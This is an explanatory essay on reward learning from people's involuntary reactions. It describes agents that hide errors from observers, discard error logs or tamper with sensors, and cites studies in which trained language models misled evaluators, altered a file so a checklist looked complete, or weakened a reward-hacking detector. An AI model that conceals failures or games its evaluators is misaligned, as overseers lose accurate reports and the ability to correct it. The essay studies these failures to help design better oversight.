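Other influences on people's reactions can matter even when those reactions initially follow errors closely. The Bremen decoder was highly accurate, but only for three movements in plain view. Training an agent with more freedom changes which movements people see. The agent could shift to new movements that people rarely notice, while the decoder stays just as accurate on the old ones. One of the three influences is enough to cause a problem if the agent can use it.

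An agent's surroundings and available actions determine whether it can affect what people perceive or how they respond. Most of the agents tested so far had little such influence, but a robot that chooses its own path has it because its arm always blocks the owner's view of something, whether or not that is useful. Training on recorded reactions doesn't rule out hiding either, since a car that could keep a hazard out of its camera's view would have lowered the stress that McDuff and Kapoor's network predicted.

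Whether an agent learns to conceal an error or avoid it depends on how much reward each option loses, and skill matters only indirectly. Concealment is often harder than doing the job properly because it requires knowing what the owner can see, and the argument for expecting concealment then fails. For example, if going around the glass lost the robot 2 points instead of 4, it would score better by going around. But if the quickest route happens to put the robot's arm in front of the glass, hiding the crack takes no skill and loses no reward.

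Suppose an owner who misses the crack at the time always finds it 200 steps later and is just as alarmed. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a penalty 200 steps away counts for about 13 percent of its size, since 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. Hiding the crack then scores about −3.65, still slightly better than the −4 for going around. With γ at 0.999, hiding it scores about −11, much worse than going around. Later discovery therefore helps only if the agent gives enough weight to distant rewards. The discovery also has to happen before the training session ends, and the system has to connect the owner's alarm to the movement that caused the damage.

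Finally, training often fails to find the best option. An agent that cannot learn its task, like the simulated arm that had only a sparse reward, is unlikely to find clever ways to hide. The number of attempts also matters a lot. If random variation produces the blocking movement once in 1,000 attempts, an agent that makes 600 attempts, about as many as one live session allows, has a 55 percent chance of never producing it. An agent that makes 250,000 attempts will produce it about 250 times. Training can also lead to the blocking movement gradually if blocking part of the view already lowers the chance of alarm.

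The premises about the agent's influence and what training finds are therefore false when the agent is weak, training is short or the scene is fixed. Nearly all experiments so far have had at least one of these limits, so their results provide little evidence about what a more capable agent would learn in an ordinary room.

### Why the agent need not intend to deceive

The robot need not have any concept of the owner, even though words like "hide" suggest that it knows what the owner can see and wants to mislead them. A simple program could try each of the three movements 100 times, keep an average score for each and then repeat whichever has the highest average. For the movement behind the arm, about 90 attempts score −1 and about 10 score −13, which averages −2.2. The program settles on that movement because its average is the highest. It stores only the three averages, with no information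 about the owner, the glass or the line of sight between them.

This program contains no plan to deceive, but the owner would still have a cupboard full of cracked glasses. A more capable agent could reach the same result by predicting what the owner will see, and it might need far fewer attempts. The difference affects how quickly the problem appears and how well the agent copes with a new room, but the same movement earns more reward in both cases.

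### Tampering, flattery and decoder errors

An agent can also get a better score than it deserves by interfering with the measurement. The robot might loosen one of the owner's electrodes or knock over the camera that records their face. The owner is still alarmed, but the signal no longer reaches the decoder. An agent can exploit decoder errors without tampering with the equipment. If the decoder tends to misread winces filmed from the side, training may favor robot errors that make the owner turn their head. The decoder then misses the owner's alarm even though every sensor works.

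In both cases the reading is wrong about the person, so designers can help by securing the sensors against tampering and retraining the decoder on the faces it misread. Neither measure helps with the glass behind the robot's arm, because the owner really is calm and a perfect decoder would report that.

Flattery also leaves the reading of the person's reaction correct. A robot that cracks a glass and then compliments the owner may get a real smile, perhaps even from someone who knows about the crack. Flattery adds a pleasant reaction, while concealment prevents an unpleasant one, so a reward for smiles encourages flattery directly. A reward based only on error responses gives much less reason to flatter, because someone who has noticed nothing wrong already produces close to the best possible score.

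These differences also determine which remedies work. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) deals with agents that "self-delude", meaning that they get a high score by changing what they observe instead of changing the world as their designers intended. A utility function is a formula that gives each outcome a value for the agent to maximize. The paper proposes calculating that value from the agent's learned model of the world instead of its raw observations. This could deal with the loosened electrode, because the model would still contain an alarmed owner. But if the utility function values only the owner's calm, the agent still scores higher by hiding the cracked glass, even though its model correctly includes the crack. The designers would have to include the glass in the utility function too, which again means listing errors in advance.

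### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early proposal to reward machines for people's expressions. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws for machines are always ambiguous and that a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes in them. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. These machines would also learn to predict happiness and treat the predictions as rewards, much as the simulated car later did with predicted pulse.

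Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticized the plan in a chapter on AI and global risk, circulated in 2006 and published in 2008. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes the central passage. Yudkowsky imagined a neural network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, and asked whether it would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligent machine built around it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The machine would seem to work during development, when it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but would go wrong once it had other ways to produce them.

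Hibbard (2006) answered the draft in an email to a public mailing list. He objected that a superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than people do and would not mistake a smiley for a face. He also pointed out that he had revised the plan in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning to recognize happiness, and people's agreement would reinforce its judgments. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

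In an email reply, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that a machine looks foolish for counting smileys as smiles only if we compare its behavior with what its programmers wanted. The machine acts on the classifier it has, and becoming more intelligent would not make it switch to the one its programmers intended. While the machine is too weak to make vast numbers of smileys, nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. By the time it can make that many, the false smiles far outweigh people's frowns. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 version.

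Hibbard had a fair point about the smileys, since counting a drawing as a happy person is a decoder error that a better decoder can correct. But Yudkowsky's argument about development doesn't depend on the smileys. A robot too clumsy to control what its owner sees will never get feedback on hidden errors, and in tests its owner's reactions will match its errors well. That match may break down when the robot becomes more skillful, which is also when its owner trusts it most. The 2004 revision would not help, because people could correctly confirm that the owner looked calm even when the robot had hidden an error.

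In a 2011 follow-up, which Loosemore also quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that even if the machine excluded every smiley and smiling doll, it would try to produce as many smiling human faces as possible. This is closer to the problem with alarm, because the decoder now correctly identifies a human smile, but the smile is no longer evidence that anyone is happy.

Loosemore sided with Hibbard. He found it incoherent to imagine a machine too intelligent for anyone to stop that still believed people wanted such an outcome. He thought a well-designed machine could check its plans against what the programmers had intended. Yudkowsky had already considered this and warned that a machine told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to produce it. Loosemore asked why a machine instructed to consult the programmers first would do that before consulting them. He thought the disaster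 scenarios assumed a rigid, logic-based AI that never doubts its own conclusions. He expected a system guided by many weak constraints at once, as he thought human minds are, to take account of context and avoid such mistakes.

He is right to ask about consulting people first, since a robot that had to show its owner the table before it finished would find it harder to benefit from blocking the view. But his broader argument doesn't remove the concern about alarm. The program that kept three averages settled on the hidden error without being intelligent enough to understand its owner's wishes and ignore them. In a more capable agent, understanding what people want changes its behavior only if its training or design rewards acting on that understanding. A contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) makes a similar point about smiles, arguing that "raw cognitive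 power does not intrinsically prevent this outcome". Human minds are not an entirely reassuring model either, since people often hide mistakes from those who would be upset by them.

Hibbard later changed his mind about the original proposal. In September 2012 he published a note titled *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, and in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) he conceded that the plan might lead machines to alter people so that they express more happiness. A drawing in the book shows a machine that first earns its reward by helping a person and then operates on the person's brain, after which the reward no longer depends on its help.

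Hibbard's 2001 column also warned that rewarding a machine for average happiness might reinforce behavior that caused the deaths of unhappy people, because their deaths would raise the average. In the later book, people who die continue to count in the average with a score of zero, so the machine gains nothing from their absence. Alarm signals have a milder version of this problem. Unless the designers treat a missing observer as missing data, an empty room counts as calm, and a robot could improve its record by doing its riskiest work after a nervous owner has left.

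The 2014 book proposes judging possible futures by people's present values, so that machines do not benefit from altering people. The machine first learns a model of each person. The simulated person then explores a simulation of a possible future and scores it between 0 and 1. Changing the real person later cannot raise this score, because it comes from the person as they are now. The robot, for example, would simulate its owner as they were this morning and have them look around a simulation of the kitchen this evening. Making the real owner harder to alarm during the day would no longer improve the robot's score. A crack in a glass would lower the score only if the simulated owner looked closely enough to find it.

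## Keeping errors out of the observer's sight

The glass that cracked behind the robot's arm is invented, but something similar happened in 2017 with a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp a ball. People judged its attempts from video. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe how the judges sometimes believed the hand was grasping the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so their positive feedback rewarded the wrong behavior.

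*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of such cases for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's outputs and developers train the system to produce outputs that people would prefer. These preferences are deliberate, so the theory needs some adjustment before it applies to involuntary alarm.

### What the observer judges

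Suppose an agent installs software on someone's computer. The computer's state at each moment includes everything that matters, such as whether an installation has failed. The agent has access to the state, but the user sees only a log of messages. Let s be the whole sequence of states, O(s) the log it produces, and G(s) its true return, the total value of what the agent did.

Different sequences can produce the same log, so the user has to guess what happened. B(s′ | o) is the probability that the user assigns to the sequence s′ after seeing the log o. The theory allows any beliefs, however foolish, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. To value a log, the user averages the true returns of the sequences that might lie behind it, weighted by these probabilities. The result is the observed return:

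G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible sequences s′. The same G appears on the right side, so the user has the right values and is wrong only about what happened.

People do not choose between two logs with perfect consistency. Lang and colleagues assume that the chance of preferring the first log is

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is the first log's observed return minus the second's, and β measures how consistent the user is. With β at 1, an advantage of 2 points gives an 88 percent chance. Standard RLHF uses the same formula but assumes that the user saw everything. From enough comparisons it recovers G_obs, apart from a constant that does not affect which policy is best, and treats it as if it were G. Training then favors the policy with the highest average observed return, J_obs, which may not have the highest average true return, J.

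The two averages would be equal for a user who knew the agent's policy exactly and drew perfect inferences from it. Someone who knew that the agent hides all its failures, for example, would not take a clean log as evidence that nothing had failed. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption about users unrealistic, and it is hard to see how anyone could know a policy that is still changing during training.

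### Two ways for a worse policy to win

The user can overestimate or underestimate what the agent did. For each sequence, the two errors are

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

so at most one of them is above zero. Averaging over everything a policy might do gives the policy's average overestimation and underestimation. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two kinds of failure, each relative to a reference policy, normally the truly best one:

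- A policy exhibits deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation and a higher observed return than the reference policy.
- A policy exhibits overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation and a lower true return than the reference policy.

In overjustification, the agent gives the user a more accurate picture but gives up too much to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser. Explaining last week's work takes 15 minutes, which leaves 45 to plan the next steps. A student who spends the whole hour on last week's work leaves the adviser better informed but gets no help with what to do next.

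Theorem 4.5 gives conditions under which the trained policy π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the truly best policy π*. It assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that π_obs has the highest observed return but not the highest true return, and that π* does not have the highest observed return.

The proof takes only a few steps. For every sequence, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G. The same is therefore true of the averages, so a policy's overestimation minus its underestimation equals J_obs − J. Call this difference the policy's evaluation error, D. Since π_obs has a higher observed return than π*,

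D(π_obs) − D(π*) > J(π*) − J(π_obs) > 0

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the theorem in much this form. A policy with a lower true return can have a higher observed return only if it gains more in evaluation error than it loses in true return. That gain requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. If overestimation has risen, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its observed return is also higher. If underestimation has fallen, it meets the definition of overjustification, because its true return is lower.

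The theorem describes the properties a bad policy must have if training selects it, but it does not predict how often that happens. Overestimation alone does not show that training has failed. In one of Lang and colleagues' small examples, the user overestimates the trained policy even though it is the best one available. In another, the user underestimates the trained policy, but it is still not the best one available.

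### Hiding error messages

In the main example, the agent first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also add a short instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had stopped after the drivers. A successful installation appears in the log with or without this instruction. People dislike hidden failures, so the scoring deducts a further r points for them.

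Let h be the probability, in the user's mind, that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure. The user values such a log at 1 − h(5 + r). A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it whenever

h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r at 1, the agent does better by showing its errors only if the user is more than 83 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure. The table gives the average returns when the installation succeeds half the time, r is 1 and h is 50 percent.

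| What the agent does | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Discarding errors lowers the true return by half a point but adds 1.5 points through evaluation error, so the user rates it one point higher overall. This is deceptive inflation, and it occurs even though the user suspects a hidden failure half the time and already dislikes them.

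Lang and colleagues also trained agents on the choices of a simulated user, varying h and r. The agents' switch from hiding errors to showing them occurred at exactly the values the formula predicts. Because the simulated user followed the theory's assumptions, this result confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real people.

### Proving that work was done

In the second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installer prints a message only if the installation fails. A verbose setting also produces a long report when it succeeds, which the user would rather not read. A successful installation adds 5 points, a failed one subtracts 1, and the long report subtracts r. A log with no mention of NumPy could mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never attempted it.

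The table is for an installation that succeeds half the time, with r set to 1. It leaves out the reward for installing Python, which is the same in every row. The trusting user is 90 percent sure that a silent log means success, and the skeptical user is 10 percent sure.

| What the agent does | True return | Observed return, trusting user | Observed return, skeptical user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
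| Installs it with default logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs it with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The trusting user gives the agent credit for work it never did. With the skeptical user, the agent gives up an average of half a point of true return to prove that it did the work. This is called overjustification. The behavior that training produces switches when the user's trust is at 30 percent.

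Default logging is the right choice, but no amount of trust from the user makes it look best. Skipping NumPy always produces a silent log, while default logging produces one only when the installation succeeds and otherwise leaves a visible error. The agent therefore gets a silent log more often by skipping the installation, whatever value the user places on silence.

### Evidence from language models

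Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human evaluators to test for this kind of failure. They trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For the reading task, they tried a general reward model based on chatbot users' preferences and another based on judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they based the reward only on whether a program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

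Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgments. Training barely improved the outputs' correctness, but evaluators approved the outputs from after training more often.

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
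|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The programming students could read every line but had too little time to follow the logic. After training, the incorrect programs had fewer functions and more tangled control flow, so the students relied more on running tests. They typically wrote three to five tests. Incorrect programs from before training usually failed the first test, while those from after training could pass them all. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and still made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model's outputs became more accurate and misled people far less often.

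In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may explain much of this. In the reading task, the reward models never received the passage, and the software cut the passages so short that the language model usually could not have found the answer. When the critics fixed these problems in one of the experiments and used a newer model, accuracy rose during training. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, where the cuts were less severe. The original team replied that flawed supervision was part of the design, because real evaluators also lack time to check long texts.

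This dispute is mostly about how closely the experiment resembled ordinary RLHF. A reward model that cannot see the passage is an extreme case of an observer with a partial view. When the model being trained cannot find the answer, it also gains little by trying to answer correctly. The reading results therefore fit the theory, but they are weak evidence of how often such failures occur when the model could have done the task properly.

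Other experiments used simulated observers. In one cited by Lang and Forré, the overseer could not tell whether the agent had reached a good object, a diamond, or a bad one, a ghost. The agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge so that a checklist appeared complete. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a language model had to build a detector for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The model wrote plausible instructions but deliberately designed them to miss subtle cases. These examples show that trained systems can exploit what an evaluator does not see, but none of them used a reward based on an involuntary reaction.

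### From preferences to involuntary reactions

To apply the theory to alarm, replace the stated preference with the reaction a person would have on average to what they saw. Let A(o) be the expected strength of the alarm signal after observation o. The observed return becomes

G_obs(s) = c − k·A(O(s))

where k is positive, and k and c convert alarm into the units of the true return.

The inequality still holds. Its proof depends only on the difference between G_obs and G, so it works for beliefs, reflexes or any other source of reward, as long as both returns are on the same scale. In the earlier example of the cracked glass, hiding the crack had a reward of −2.2 and a true value of −11, while going around the glass had −4 for both. Hiding the crack had an evaluation error of 8.8 points and a true value 7 points lower than going around, so its reward was 1.8 points higher.

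Lang and colleagues assumed that each state always produces the same observation, because RLHF infers returns from choices and the inference goes wrong when observations vary at random. This assumption is unnecessary when the agent receives the alarm signal directly as its reward, because the agent then maximizes the average of that signal even if the owner looks away at random half the time.

However, the labels mean less here than in the original theory, where overestimation means that the user believes something false. With alarm, it means only that the reaction was milder than the event deserved, which includes the case of an owner who sees the crack and shrugs. The choice of c can also determine which label applies. A high enough c always puts the observed return above the true one, so every failure counts as inflation, while a low enough c makes every failure count as overjustification,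 although the agent behaves the same way. Designers could choose a sensible scale by recording reactions to events of known value that the observer can see fully.

The belief model does not apply to reactions, because a reaction is not an estimate of total value and may instead reflect surprise or even pleasure. The timing also differs. Someone comparing two logs judges the whole sequence at the end and can use a late clue to reinterpret an early step, whereas a person reacting on the spot has only what they have seen so far. If that person later discovers an earlier error, they react at that point, perhaps while the robot is doing something harmless.

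Lang and colleagues also assume that the observer is stateless, meaning that the observer would value the same log the same way the first time and the hundredth. A person's alarm, however, depends on what they have come to expect, how tired they are and what frightened them a minute ago. The inequality still holds if s includes everything the person has experienced with the agent and A depends on all of it. But the agent can then raise its reward by changing the person as well as by changing what they see.

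### Why an honest reaction does not help

Involuntary signals have an advantage over ratings when the observer has noticed an error but would not report it, because people cannot easily fake these signals. A polite person may approve of a robot's work even though its error made them sweat. The brain may also respond to errors that people see but have no time to report, as the maze test by Xu and colleagues suggested.

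The observers in Lang and colleagues' theory have the right values and report their estimates honestly. The agent still learns to hide errors, because the feedback can depend only on what reached the observer. If two events look the same to the observer, the expected reaction is the same, however sincere it is.

One of Lang and colleagues' abstract examples shows how serious this is. Translated to the household robot, it goes like this. The robot has to put glasses away in a cupboard with a solid door, and it has three options:

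- It can leave the glasses on the table.
- It can shove them into the cupboard, which always cracks one.
- It can stack them carefully in the cupboard, but one time in twenty it runs out of time and leaves them on the table.

The owner wants careful stacking but sees only glasses on the table or a closed cupboard. If the owner reacts better to the closed cupboard, shoving scores highest because it always ends with a closed cupboard. If the owner reacts better to the glasses on the table, leaving them there scores highest. Careful stacking can at best tie with the other two, and only if the owner reacts equally to both sights. So no feedback based on these two sights, whether from a questionnaire or an electrode, can teach the robot to stack carefully.

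A person giving a deliberate rating can check for hidden errors first, for example by opening a cupboard. The system measures an involuntary reaction in the second after a movement, before the person can check. Involuntary feedback may therefore be worse than a considered rating for catching errors that are out of sight, even if it is better for catching errors that people see but don't mention.

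Some actions keep information from the observer without leading them to believe anything false. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines an action as interfering with observation if some other action would have given the observer a more informative view of the state. A robot that moves its arm in front of a glass interferes in this sense if it could have moved in a way that left the glass in view. The definition applies regardless of motive, so it includes cases where an assistant withholds information for the observer's benefit.

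### The uneasy observer

People do not always stay calm when they cannot see what is happening. An owner who loses sight of the robot's hand may become tense, especially if they found a cracked glass the week before. If a blocked view alarms the owner enough, the robot no longer benefits from hiding its errors, just as the agent in the CUDA example did better by showing its errors once the user was suspicious enough.

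But a suspicious user also penalizes an agent that is silent without hiding anything. Suppose CUDA has only a 10 percent chance of installing successfully, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. The user is 90 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure, and r is still 1.

| What the agent does | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −4.4 |
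| Installs CUDA and logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and discards errors | −3.4 | −2.86 |

The agent learns to attempt an installation that will almost certainly fail, to show that it is hiding nothing. This lowers the true return by 3.5 points. A more trusting user would not solve the problem, because the agent would attempt the installation and discard the errors. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, stopping is the right choice, but it never has the highest observed return, however suspicious the user is. Attempting the installation and discarding the errors always has a higher observed return, because it either succeeds visibly or produces the same error-free log as stopping.

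A robot with an uneasy owner could learn similar habits. Suppose the quickest safe route passes behind a kitchen counter. Nothing breaks there, but the owner tenses up when the robot is out of sight, which lowers its reward by 3 points. A longer route in full view loses only 2 points for the extra time. The robot therefore learns to take the longer route, although the shorter one is better by 2 points if the true return leaves out the owner's discomfort. The robot might also learn to hold up each glass for inspection before putting it away. This is safer than hiding cracks, and many owners would accept the delay, but a reward based on their unease does not reflect whether what they learn justifies the delay.

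The sensors also may not detect any unease that a blocked view causes. A decoder that checks for an error-related potential just after each movement may find none if the observer cannot see the movement. Slower signals such as pulse or skin conductance seem more suitable, although many other things affect them. None of the experiments that used reactions as rewards measured how people responded to a blocked view.

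### Modeling what the observer believed

Lang and colleagues propose correcting how the feedback is interpreted. Standard RLHF attributes the user's approval to what the agent actually did, but their version uses a known B to attribute it to what the user thought the agent did. With the robot hand, the training system would infer from the judges' approval that people like grasping, and would then stop rewarding a hand that was only in front of the ball.

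This requires enough information to work out G from the feedback. Two return functions are indistinguishable if every possible observation would lead the user to the same average value under both. Theorem 5.2 shows that even unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of B determine G only up to a constant and a set of such differences, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. In mathematical terms, it is

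ker B ∩ im Γ

where im Γ contains every return function that some assignment of rewards to states could produce, and ker B contains those whose average value is zero after every observation.

The feedback is enough to determine the true returns in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. The feedback therefore determines only the average value of these two successes. If the user thinks both equally likely, values of 10 and 10 produce the same feedback as values of 110 for success with errors discarded and −90 for success with normal logging. A system that settled on the second pair would teach the agent to discard errors, even with a perfect model of the user.

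In a small simulation, Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with the corrected version in four settings, two for each example. The standard version failed in all four, while the corrected version found the best policy in three. In the fourth, a CUDA setting with this ambiguity, the corrected version still hid errors. The other CUDA setting was also ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attributed the success there to luck. In another example, some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behavior than standard RLHF.

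The method also requires a model of what each person believes after every possible observation. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in this model cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not assign probabilities to complete histories of a complex environment and that beliefs vary from person to person. They suggest modeling people's expectations about the few features that matter to them.

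Lang and Forré develop this suggestion. They model a person as valuing an outcome by adding up its features, such as "the ball is in the hand", each weighted by how much the person likes it. A belief is a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present. The true returns can then be recovered if the features of every possible outcome are weighted sums of the features people perceive in the available observations.

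In their example, a hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid. The observer looks from below and cannot tell the upper row from the lower one. A reward that favored pressing in one arrangement and punished it equally in the mirror image would cancel out in the observer's feedback, so the system could not rule it out. If the designers assume that people do not care which way up the scene is, the system can rule out such a reward and identify the true one.

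Instead of an exact list of each person's features, designers could use a richer model, provided that linear formulas can translate its features into the person's in a way that also matches the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might serve this purpose, but their purely theoretical paper does not test the idea. Li and colleagues object that such approaches depend on beliefs specified by hand, which do not carry over to open-ended tasks. They train a monitor against the agent instead.

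For alarm, the system would have to interpret the owner's reaction as a response to what the owner believed had happened. If the owner is calm because they think the glass is intact, the system should learn that intact glasses are fine. It should learn that cracked ones are not from the owner's reactions to cracks in plain view. It could then penalize the robot for cracking a glass behind its arm even though the owner never reacted. But this works only if the system can detect the crack itself, such as with a sensor in the gripper, and knows that the owner did not see it. The owner must also have reacted to similar damage before. If some kind of damage only ever happens out of sight, the owner's reactions contain no information about how much they would mind it.

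## When sparing the observer alarm is legitimate

A nurse who covers a needle and a robot that cracks a glass behind its arm both leave someone calmer by keeping something out of sight. Few people would object to what the nurse does. A reward based on alarm would be the same for both, so designers need another way to tell them apart.

### Alarm as harm and alarm as evidence

Alarm is unpleasant, so preventing it can be a benefit in itself. In *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026) treat psychological harm as a loss that engineers should analyze in its own right. They quote a definition of psychological safety under which a robot's motion, appearance, gaze or speech should cause no stress. They also note that physically safe behavior can seem dangerous if it is unusual and the vehicle does not make its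 intention clear.

Alarm is also evidence that something may be wrong. It can lead an owner to check the glass and designers to correct the robot. An agent that prevents the alarm but not the error removes that warning.

Alarm is often both. The earlier cracked-glass example left the owner's distress out of the true values. If that distress does 2 points of harm, cracking the glass in full view is worth −12, cracking it behind the arm −11.2, and going around it −4. Hiding the crack is then slightly better than showing it, but going around the glass is still far better than either. These figures also leave out what the owner could do if they knew about the crack, such as throwing the glass away before someone drinks from it.

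Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues show what such information can be worth with an example in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. An assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine that keeps no log, and succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it does not. Without a log, running it would lose half a point on average, so the user does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns on logging first, the user runs the experiment only after a success and gains half a point on average. An assistant that shares the user's goals therefore exposes its own failures. In the earlier CUDA example, where the agent learned to discard error messages, the user only rated the log and had no later decision to make.

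### Four cases

Dentists already disguise needles. *Effectiveness of Camouflaged Syringe on Dental Anxiety and Pain* (Darwish, Al Monaqel and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in Damascus that compared an ordinary syringe with one in a crocodile-shaped case. The 70 children were six to nine years old and took part with their parents' consent. After the injection, their anxiety averaged 1.7 on a five-point scale of faces with the crocodile and 2.4 with the ordinary syringe. Observers scored their pain behavior at 3.0 out of 10 with the crocodile and 4.1 with the ordinary syringe. Pulse rates did not differ significantly. *The Effect of Using a Camouflaged Dental Syringe on Children’s Anxiety* also found better behavior but no difference in heart rate. A robot nurse rewarded for calm behavior might therefore learn to disguise the needle, while one rewarded for a low pulse would gain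 little reward from doing so.

Hiding the needle also seems to help people who inject themselves, even though they know the injection is coming. *Analyzing the impact of subcutaneous injection needle, device, and administration characteristics* reviews five studies of hidden or retractable needles with 644 participants. Overall, the studies favored these devices on fear and ease of use, although one had no comparison group. In another, participants ranked the hidden needle as the injector's most useful feature.

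Smooth braking is an even simpler case. *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) reports that the variation in drivers' heart rates as they stopped at intersections grew by about 1.2 beats per minute for each extra meter per second squared of braking, and by less in older drivers. A gentle stop at a red light spares people this stress, and everyone in the car can see why it is slowing down.

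Suppose a self-driving car nearly hits a cyclist while its passenger is looking at a phone, then reports only that it slowed for traffic. The passenger stays calm but never learns of a reason to end the trip or complain to the manufacturer.

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested a milder kind of concealment. Thirty-nine people took three rides of about four minutes each in a driving simulator while a voice explained the car's decisions. On one ride the voice was deliberately vague, calling pedestrians "road users" and traffic lights "traffic signs", which would have hidden mistakes in what the car perceived. On the other two, it gave details that exposed such mistakes.

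| Voice | Announcements with a mistake | Anxiety (1–7) | Wish to take over (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None audible | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific | 1 of 22 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific | 12 of 24 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

When the car perceived its surroundings well, detailed explanations made passengers no more anxious than vague ones did. A car rewarded for keeping passengers calm would therefore benefit from being vague mainly when its perception was poor, which is also when passengers have the most reason to want details. A reward based on gaze might have missed this difference in anxiety, because Omeiza and colleagues found no significant link between eye movements and anxiety.

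The passengers' anxiety was reasonable, although one could argue that the vague voice spared people a needless worry because the mistakes never affected the driving. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) had found that mistakes without consequences did not significantly affect passengers. But a car that misidentifies half of what it announces could easily make a dangerous mistake on another trip, and the passengers had no way of knowing that the simulator ruled this out.

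When a harmless robot frightens people by its looks, their alarm is misleading evidence about the robot. Giving it a friendlier shell prevents the fright and hides no error. Explaining that the robot is harmless may not be enough. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* describes how people respond emotionally to robots even when they know the robots are machines, and fear could persist in the same way.

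### A test and its limits

These cases suggest two questions. Would the observer still be alarmed if they knew everything relevant about what the agent did? And would they want to know? If both answers are yes, it is hard to justify keeping what the agent did from them.

| Case | Still alarmed if fully informed? | Would they want to know? | Is sparing them alarm legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered needle | Often | They already know, but may prefer not to look | Yes |
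| Smooth stop at a red light | No | There is nothing more to tell | Yes |
| Hidden near miss | Probably | Many would | Only if they agreed beforehand |
| Friendlier shell on a harmless robot | Perhaps, by the old shell | There is no error to tell them about | Yes |

People disagree about the second question. Hammami, Attalah and Al Qadire (2010), in *Which medical error to disclose to patients and by whom?*, surveyed 902 people at a hospital's outpatient clinics in Saudi Arabia. About 36 percent wanted to hear even about errors that did no harm, 60 percent only about harmful ones, and 4.5 percent about none. In earlier studies that they cite, 88 to 92 percent wanted to hear about near misses. One clinician quoted in *The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals* justified silence by saying, "My job is to relieve anxiety, not to create it". This view treats alarm only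 as a harm, and it is convenient for whoever made the error.

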